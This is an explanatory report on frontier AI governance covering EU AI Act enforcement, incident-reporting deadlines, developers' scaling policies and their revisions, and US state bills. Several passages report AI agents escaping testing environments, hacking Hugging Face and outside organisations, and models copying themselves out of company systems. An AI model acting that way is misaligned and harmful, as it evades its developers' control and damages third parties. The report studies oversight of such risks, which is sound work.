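Signatories to the Code must define which attackers their security is meant to stop. At minimum, these include a group roughly equal to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to a million euros to spend, as well as insiders, including disgruntled employees and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, though a company must plan for any other attackers it expects. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

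For incidents, the Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines.

| What the model was involved in | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model's copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

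The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Models already on the market when the duties began have a further transition period, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out.

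The AI Office can now demand documents and information from developers under Article 91 of the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the foundation of enforcement, since the Office cannot judge compliance without knowing what a model can do and how the company trained it. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets it request access to the model, including source code.

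Article 93 gives the European Commission its strongest powers. The Commission may request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined. The AI Office may first hold a formal dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

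Article 93 allows the Commission to request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties common to all general-purpose models and the rules on representatives in the EU, but oddly it does not mention Article 55. Before requesting measures against a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". It can request a recall without such a finding, as long as the recall is "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore request a recall more easily than an extra safeguard, though a court would probably expect it to try the milder measure first.

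The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with sales of 10 billion euros could pay up to 300 million, compared with up to 700 million for a breach of Article 5. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it considers promises made under the Code when setting the amount. It can fine a company for breaking Article 55 without first making a request under Article 93.

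Few people are available to use these powers. Earlier in 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The enforcement unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Fortune (2026) reported plans to add 38 people to the Office. The Commission prefers to start with informal technical dialogue and use its formal powers only if that fails.

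### The first months of enforcement

The Office faced a difficult case before its powers took effect. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later, Anthropic said its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public, officials said in a report on Euronext.

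On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* is by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. In Mätzler's experience, the Office had been very cooperative during the first year, but the requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready. Companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55.

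The Commission took a harder tone on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict or recall their models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously spoken of recalls in connection with specific incidents. On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and self-improving AI systems, according to the European Commission.

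Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies but said the Office's requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

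By early December, the press had reported requests for information and an inquiry, but no fine or recall. The reporting system seems to have worked to some extent, since the Commission heard about the incidents early. But the incidents also show the limits of duties that rely on a developer's own precautions, because both companies had signed the Code and their models still got out of tests that were supposed to be safe.

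### Does the Act cover models that a company uses only internally?

The inquiry may depend on whether the Act covers research and testing, which the legislators left unclear. Lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that the Act exempts both, which would put the hacks outside the AI Office's authority. A related dispute concerns internal deployment, where a company makes a model available only to its own staff.

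Internal deployment matters because a developer's best model is often one that the public cannot use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A company may also use such a model to design its successor, with fewer people checking each step. California's 2025 law on advanced models expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but the EU AI Act has no such explicit requirement.

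Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the case that the Act covers AI systems companies use internally. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying a system "for own use". A company that gives its engineers an assistant built on a new model appears to do that. The Act excludes research, testing and development only until someone places the model or system on the market or puts it into service. On this reading, the exclusion ends when staff begin to use the system for real work. A separate exception covers systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but an assistant that also writes product code or handles personnel files would not qualify.

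Under one of the Act's recitals, the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

The opposing case starts from the difference between a system and a model. The Act covers both placing systems on the market and putting them into service. For general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market, as Apollo Research acknowledges, and the duties in Article 55 apply to models. The definition of a general-purpose model also makes an exception for unreleased research models, which supports the same reading. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals,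 accordingly concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Recitals can help interpret the articles but cannot create duties that the articles do not contain.

The wording seems to favor the narrower reading for a model that a company never sells in any form. The broader reading fits the law's purpose better, because a model can escape or help build a dangerous successor even if it has no customers. But even the broader reading may miss many such models, because the definition refers to own use "in the Union" and most leading developers do their research in the United States. Pistillo therefore also considers arguments based on staff in Europe or on the use of a system's output there.

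The law is clearer for a model that the company later sells. Article 55 covers risks from development, and signatories to the Code have agreed to manage risk across a model's whole life, including before release. The Code also counts a signatory's own use of a model as use. A signatory's reports on its released models must describe how it has used them to develop others and what it plans for the next six months, so the AI Office should learn something about internal work even if it cannot regulate all of it.

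How the Act applies to the hacks may therefore depend largely on which models were involved. The exemption for testing would be a weaker defence for a company testing a model already on sale.

### Model K

Model K took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, three times the threshold of 10^25. Ten thousand of the chips described earlier would have passed the threshold on about the twelfth day of a five-week run. But the developer knew from the start how long the run would be, so its two weeks to notify the Commission began when it settled on the plan. The developer could try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, but it would be unlikely to succeed because the model outperforms most experts in several fields.

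If the company has signed the Code, it must approve its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it sells the model in the EU. It then tests Model K for the four compulsory risks. If it estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the model will contribute to a catastrophe, it can report this as a number, or as "unlikely" with "critical" severity. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies whether that level of risk is acceptable.

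The decision will depend mainly on the company's tiers. Suppose that, under its framework, the company cannot release a model without further safeguards if novices using it can complete half the steps in a test of dangerous laboratory skills. To leave a margin for error, the company acts at 40 percent. Novices using Model K complete 35 percent of the steps, so the company may release it. A more cautious competitor with a limit of 30 percent would have to hold back the same model. Both companies would have followed the Code if they had justified their limits.

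If the AI Office disagreed with the first company, it could request the test data, evaluate Model K itself, and ask for stronger safeguards or a withdrawal from the EU market. It could fine the company for refusing. This would probably happen after the release, and a withdrawal would leave the American version on sale. If the company instead kept Model K for its engineers in San Francisco and never sold it, the Office would first have to establish that the Act applied.

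## How do developers' own threshold frameworks work, and have the commitments held?

The safety frameworks that the EU's code of practice requires began as voluntary company policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company promised to test for dangerous abilities and to hold a model back if matching safeguards were not ready. The companies have mostly added the safeguards, but all three have loosened the promise to hold models back. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to do so unilaterally.

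### Anthropic's original policy

Anthropic (2023) aimed its Responsible Scaling Policy at catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic borrowed the policy's numbered levels from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy placed a chess program at AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) and the chatbots of 2023 at ASL-2. ASL-3 was the first level with demanding requirements.

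A model reached ASL-3 if it crossed either of two capability thresholds. It crossed the misuse threshold if "access to the model would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It crossed the autonomy threshold if it succeeded in half of a listed set of tasks that a model would need to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic looked at underlying ability, so a model that knew how to make a weapon counted even if it refused to explain, because a thief could cheaply train the refusals away.

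Anthropic's policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing, so a developer cannot avoid a test by training more efficiently. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so if a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, the tests should show warning signs at 10. A model that shows none at 9 units must be tested again by 36, well short of 60.

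ASL-3 required two sets of safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model further, Anthropic had to secure its parameters well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and governments could do so only at significant expense. The company could release the model only if leading experts had spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get seriously harmful help from it and had failed.

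Anthropic committed to pause training if a model triggered the tests before the required security was ready. It would then check whether it had set the tests too cautiously. If it had not, training could resume only with the safeguards in place. If the model had already passed the real threshold, the company would lock down the model's parameters and consider deleting them. It promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with its own AI.

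This was quite a strict conditional prohibition, but Anthropic had written the condition, would judge whether it had met it, and could change the policy with its board's approval.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have the same basic design. The table shows how each company worded a threshold for misuse.

| Framework | A threshold | If safeguards are not ready |
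|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" | Pause training or delay release |
| OpenAI, 2025 version | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats | No release; at a higher threshold, no further development |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" | Put release or development on hold, or add further protocols such as more precise tests |

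"Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done anyway, and OpenAI fixes the comparison at the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline matters because if a company compared each new model only with the last one, or with its rivals' latest, every step might look small while the total danger became very large. Anthropic guarded against this in 2023 with a footnote saying that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

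OpenAI uses two thresholds for each type of risk. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. For biological weapons, under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development at Critical until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was less definite, because its phrase "further protocols" could mean something short of a halt.

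### The argument of October 2023

Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, people who shared its fears of catastrophe were arguing about whether these policies helped. The outcome of the argument had some practical importance because the British government was encouraging companies to write such policies before the Bletchley summit.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. Hubinger argued that people who call for an immediate pause have to explain what would end it, and that they usually did not. A threshold policy states when to stop and what would allow work to resume. Companies, and later governments, might also agree more readily to stop at some plainly dangerous point than to stop now. Hubinger added that testers can check whether a model is able to do something dangerous by training it to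 try, but have no reliable way to tell whether a very capable model would choose to do it. A policy that required evidence of good intentions from such models would therefore halt development until someone learned how to provide that evidence.

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who disclosed being married to Anthropic's president, reached a similar view from a more pessimistic starting point. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky preferred a worldwide pause but did not think one was available, and worried that if only some developers paused, less careful ones would catch up. Threshold policies could win support from people who thought the danger was distant, because the policies would require little of developers until tests showed it was closer.

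Siméon Campos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, replied with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. Campos pointed out that Anthropic had skipped the first step of established risk management, which is to state an acceptable level of risk as a probability and a severity. It had instead listed capabilities and used words such as "unlikely" without saying whether they meant 1 percent or 30. Campos thought this falsely reassured governments, and that the name "responsible scaling" implied scaling would continue. Campaigners for an immediate halt saw the policies as permission to keep building, with a promise to stop later that nobody could enforce.

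Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation that had helped Anthropic design its policy, thought that good threshold policies would reduce the risk substantially and that a global, enforced pause covering computer hardware would reduce it further. But Christiano expected such a pause to be costly and politically difficult, and so did not think it should be the only option. Christiano did not see voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, but thought they could prepare the way for it.

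Much of this disagreement was about whether companies would pause when they needed to. Hubinger's route to a pause works only if the threshold triggers in time and the company keeps its promise even when stopping would mean falling behind its competitors. Campos and the campaigners doubted that either would happen.

### From promises to a legal duty

Governments took up the idea of risk thresholds at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to set thresholds, to publish frameworks before the next summit in February 2025, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below their thresholds. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The commitments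 carried no penalty for breaking them. By the deadline, xAI had only a draft framework ready, and some signatories had nothing.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

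SB 53 imposes risk-based obligations but sets no limit on risk. Each company chooses its own thresholds and need not commit to stopping at any of them. It may also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore penalize a company for violating its current framework, but not for replacing it with a more lenient one.

### The thresholds of 2025

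Developers' commitments faced their first serious tests in 2025. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. It could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that it did. The safeguards included classifiers (separate AI filters that detect dangerous requests and answers) and tighter controls on access to the model's parameters.

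OpenAI made a similar decision in July, when it classified its ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google DeepMind's early-warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction, and the company added protections.

These cases count in favour of the frameworks. Each company acted on a suspicion, as a cautious policy should require when tests are inconclusive, even though the safeguards cost money and annoyed some legitimate users. But each company also released its model with safeguards that were ready, or that it judged to be ready, so the promise to hold a model back remained untested.

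Anthropic had meanwhile been changing its conditions. The table draws on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allows up to six months between full assessments, up from three; removes the fixed sixfold buffer; makes the autonomy threshold a prompt for more testing; adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next level before building a model at the current one |
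| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaces the unilateral promise to stop |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause; clarifies the threshold for AI research |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets a trust that helps oversee the company request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
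| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for AI research |

Some of the early changes corrected rules that had worked badly. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late, and says that the three-month interval encouraged rushed work. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. This lapse is more worrying, because a weak test can fail to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be low.

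Version 2.2 is harder to excuse because Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it. The company said that the danger at ASL-3 came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the parameters. That may be right, but a rule is a weak constraint if the company that wrote it can relax it just before having to comply.

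### How the promise to stop was dropped

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from more demanding measures that the whole industry should take, and says of the latter that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

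Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. The careful company also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, it also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

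The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither requirement covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that most worried critics in 2023. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

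The change reversed the principle in the 2023 footnote. Anthropic may now argue that its models add little to the danger because other companies' models are dangerous too. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the decision, and the company must publish its analysis of the competition.

According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Defenders replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. A footnote in the 2024 version had warned that the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. The policy's text supports that defence, but it does not answer the complaint, because Anthropic had promoted the commitment to pause without making this condition prominent. Its *Responsible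 Capability Scaling* called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy, and few readers would have guessed that it depended on rivals' conduct. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, led the rewrite of the policy.

The other two companies' frameworks already allowed for the same argument. OpenAI's April 2025 revision lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Its September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful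 manipulation.

Anthropic's new policy fits poorly with the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards fail, because that commitment has no exception for when competitors are careless. Anthropic could argue that each signatory decides which risks are intolerable. Its similar commitment under the European code of practice still stands.

Other parts of the policy became stronger. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that covers its released models and its riskiest internal ones, and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. If a report involves a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must show outside reviewers a nearly complete version. The company also grades itself against a public list of safety goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of them in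 October 2026, about three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method that did at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find ways around its filters for biological and chemical weapons. These risk-based obligations are useful, but none of them requires Anthropic to hold back a model.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The threshold for AI research matters more than the others because models that greatly accelerate research could bring all the other dangers sooner. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

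Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a threefold gain from more compute and a threefold gain from better methods, the total is ninefold. Because gains multiply, two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), and the threshold would require roughly that in one year. This is much harder than doubling each researcher's output. The July 2026 revision added that progress must be likely to accelerate further. The threshold would not be met if AI tools only kept progress steady while other sources of improvement ran out.

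Measuring this has been difficult. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, saw the private version of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had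 found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

Anthropic then changed its answer in the documents for its stock market flotation. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

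Judging by expectation is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. When the threshold is met, the policy calls for ambitious security projects, detailed logging of AI development, and systematic tests of whether Claude behaves as its developers intend. Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. The policy recommends that the industry adopt security roughly good enough to resist well-resourced states, but Anthropic does not commit to doing so on its own. The 2025 version also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic could not go past without the matching safeguards.

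The tests that Hubinger hoped would lead to a pause did eventually give a warning, but by then Anthropic had withdrawn the promise under which that warning could have led to a halt. Campos was right that vague thresholds would be hard to apply, and Christiano's view that voluntary policies would not be enough has held up best. The frameworks have worked better as a way of getting safeguards built than as a way of committing developers to pause.

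### The pacing proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that these models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. The delay was close to the pause that the company no longer had to make. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted it, and Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company had also paused some model launches. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model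 that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve the capabilities of later ones.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model to estimate that the delay would give the world a median of two to three more days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Both assessments may be right, since a six-week delay could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous system.

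The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same forecasting model because it slows the loop in which each AI model helps build the next. If Anthropic maintained the wait throughout a period of rapid acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and the forecast depends on many debatable assumptions.

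*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, also proposed principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and give resident evaluators roughly the access that employees have. A compulsory waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days would replace Anthropic's voluntary 14-day one. The government could block any release, internal training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, whereas the 2023 policy left such decisions to the developer.

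Amodei still rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable". The essay argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that safe development is possible, and says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe safe development was possible. Lifland supports the powers to test and block, but wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe needs many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about method, preferring to cap the computing power companies use for AI research rather than halt models at capability thresholds, because the science of judging whether a model is safe is still too weak to avoid contested decisions.

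OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. One suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

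OpenAI's proposal for shared safety checks keeps the threshold design of 2023 but puts more emphasis on competition between developers. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, while a common rule would let each company see what its rivals must do. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass. OpenAI also said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The proposal would become a conditional prohibition if companies or governments adopted it with a definite threshold and someone to judge whether developers had met it, but until then each company still decides for itself.

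### Model K

Suppose that Model K's developer cannot rule out that the model would seriously help a novice make a known biological weapon. The model's filters work well, but its defences against theft need three more months of work.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the developer would have to stop training Model K and keep it off the market for those three months. OpenAI's 2025 framework would also delay the release, unless a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards and the company chose to adjust its requirements. Under a policy like Anthropic's from July 2026, the developer would promise to build the missing protections and would have to describe them honestly in its next risk report. The policy's mandatory delay rules would not apply, because Model K cannot automate AI research.

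None of these policies caps the probability of catastrophe, so the developer's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance each year would not decide whether Model K stays on the market. Under the 2026 policy, the developer does consider whether the benefits justify the risk, and it may take its competitors into account. If three rivals sell similar models with similar risks, the four together create a yearly risk of about 4 in 1,000. Withdrawing Model K would lower that to about 3 in 1,000 at best, and the reduction would be smaller if its users moved to a rival. Each of the four companies could use this argument to justify staying on the market, and if they all did, the total would remain at about 4 in 1,000.

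Model K took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, less than a third of the amount that brings a developer under California's SB 53. Unless the company had also trained a model above that threshold, the law would not require it to publish a framework or to follow its voluntary one.

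## Which proposals forbid a model only when it is too dangerous?

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to hold back a model whose risks exceed a limit they chose themselves. The legislatures of California and New York tried to turn that kind of promise into law by passing bills that let companies build powerful models but forbade them to release one that was too dangerous. Neither ban is in force, because California's governor vetoed that state's bill and New York repealed its ban about three months after enacting it.

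Two other proposals make the ban depend on testing. A bill in the US Senate, S. 2938, would let a company release a powerful model only if the company took part in government testing. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes that developers should not be allowed to build one kind of AI once it is too capable for anyone to test safely.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who decides | When the ban applies |
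|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Using or releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sues | Before any use beyond training and testing |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | Deploying a model if that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sues | Before deployment, including the developer's own use |
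| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Operating without a filed disclosure statement | A state office, which does not judge the model's risk | From development onwards |
| S. 2938, US Senate, 2025 | Releasing a model without taking part in federal testing | The Energy Department runs the tests, but nobody rules on the risk | Before release outside the company |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2024 | Building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents | Government, in advance, for the whole class | Before anyone builds the agent |

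### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol describing how it would test the model and when it would shut it down. Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one.

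Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The term covered other harms of similar gravity, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

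The bill then forbade the developer to release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable such a harm. The ban also covered the company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. It therefore clearly applied to internal deployment, which the EU AI Act may or may not cover.

The developer made the first judgement about a model's risk, and no official had to approve the model. The developer had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance no later than 30 days after the model came into use. An attorney general who thought the risk unreasonable could sue, and a court would decide. The bill also created a Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations, such as changes to the compute threshold, rather than individual models.

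"Unreasonable" is a familiar standard in American accident law, where courts weigh the danger of an act against its usefulness and the cost of making it safer. Judge Learned Hand's 1947 version, the best known, requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a court values each life at $10 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A filter that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk saves $5 million a year, so leaving it out would be unreasonable. With the filter, the expected loss is $5 million a year, and a court could well find the release reasonable if the model is worth billions to its users.

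SB 1047 did not contain this formula, and a court might have applied a stricter test to risks of mass death. The bill listed factors for judging a developer's care, including how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks and whether its protocol was better or worse than those of similar developers. That comparison would have made the standard depend partly on how careful the rest of the industry was.

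The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation before anyone came to harm. But except for breaches of the whistleblower rules, developers could be fined only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

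### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing, but agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

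State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's main author, replied that Newsom had faulted it both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. Wiener wrote on X that the veto meant companies building extremely powerful technology "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Teri Olle, the director of a group that co-sponsored the bill, said in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had given up the country's most promising opportunity for responsible guardrails.

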